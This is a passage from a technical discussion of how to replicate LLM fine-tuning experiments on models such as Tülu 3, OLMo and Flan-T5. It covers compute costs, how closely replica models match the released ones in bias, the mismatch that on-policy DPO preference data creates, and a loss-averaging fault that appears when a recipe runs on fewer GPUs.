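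The compute needed depends heavily on hardware and model size. Itzhak and colleagues report 5 days per OLMo run and 10 days per T5 run on four A40 GPUs, which are older and slower than the H100s Ai2 used. At that rate, six runs of each take 90 days on one four-GPU machine, or 8,640 GPU-hours. One SFT run for Tülu 3 70B used 64 GPUs for 50 hours, so the 12-run design would need 38,400 GPU-hours and cost about $77,000. Trying three learning rates in each cell beforehand would add 12 runs and double either total.

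### How a re-run can mislead

Most teams can afford to retrain only small models on reduced data. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of the Tülu 2 data. This kept dataset size from confounding the swap, but their T5 models were trained on about 2% of the dataset used for the released model.

They also used LoRA, which needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A method that changes the base model less might preserve more of its biases, which would favour the paper's conclusion. The six fully fine-tuned public models only partly address this concern, since they have different base models and partly different data.

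The copies were only rough replicas. Their bias scores, averaged over three seeds, correlated with those of the released models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. On status-quo bias, the released Flan-T5 scored 0.86, while its three copies scored −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52. The copies came much closer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 51% against 55%. A replica can therefore pass a capability check and still differ from the original in the behaviour under study.

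Preference data raise a different problem because developers often build the pairs for a particular model. Of the 271,409 pairs in Tülu 3's 8B preference data, 19,444 come from a set that includes answers from Tülu's own SFT model. Lambert and colleagues found that including such answers improved the DPO model.

Suppose a researcher changes the SFT data and then runs DPO with the published pairs. Some of those pairs correct behaviors of the original SFT model that the new model may not share. Generating new pairs would fix the mismatch, but the DPO data would then differ between the two arms. The researcher has to choose between testing the effect of the same data, by keeping the pairs, and testing the effect of the same procedure, by regenerating them. The claim has to specify which one was tested.

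Poor tuning can make an algorithm look weak. Researchers can address this by giving each arm the same tuning budget, or by comparing the arms at equal changes in behaviour, as the saved checkpoints in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* would permit. Using one learning rate for every algorithm isn't necessarily fair, because a rate that suits SFT can be far too high for DPO.

Even the number of GPUs can alter a recipe. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and one of 90, with total losses $l_1$ and $l_2$. If the software processes them together, the average loss is

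$$\frac{l_1+l_2}{100},$$

and every token counts equally. If limited memory forces it to process them separately and then average the results, the loss becomes

$$\frac12\left(\frac{l_1}{10}+\frac{l_2}{90}\right),$$

and each token of the short answer counts nine times as much as a token of the long one. Lambert and colleagues traced a gap in performance largely to this fault in a widely used training library and switched to summing the loss. A university group that repeats a recipe on fewer GPUs could bring the fault back while copying every published setting, and its model would learn more from short answers than the original did.

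Retraining the original condition helps catch such problems. If the replica's stage difference falls well outside the range that new seeds would produce, something in the setup has changed, and the researcher should find out what before interpreting any other arm. If nobody can find the cause, the experiment may still show that a dataset or algorithm matters in the replica, but it can't explain what happened in the released model.
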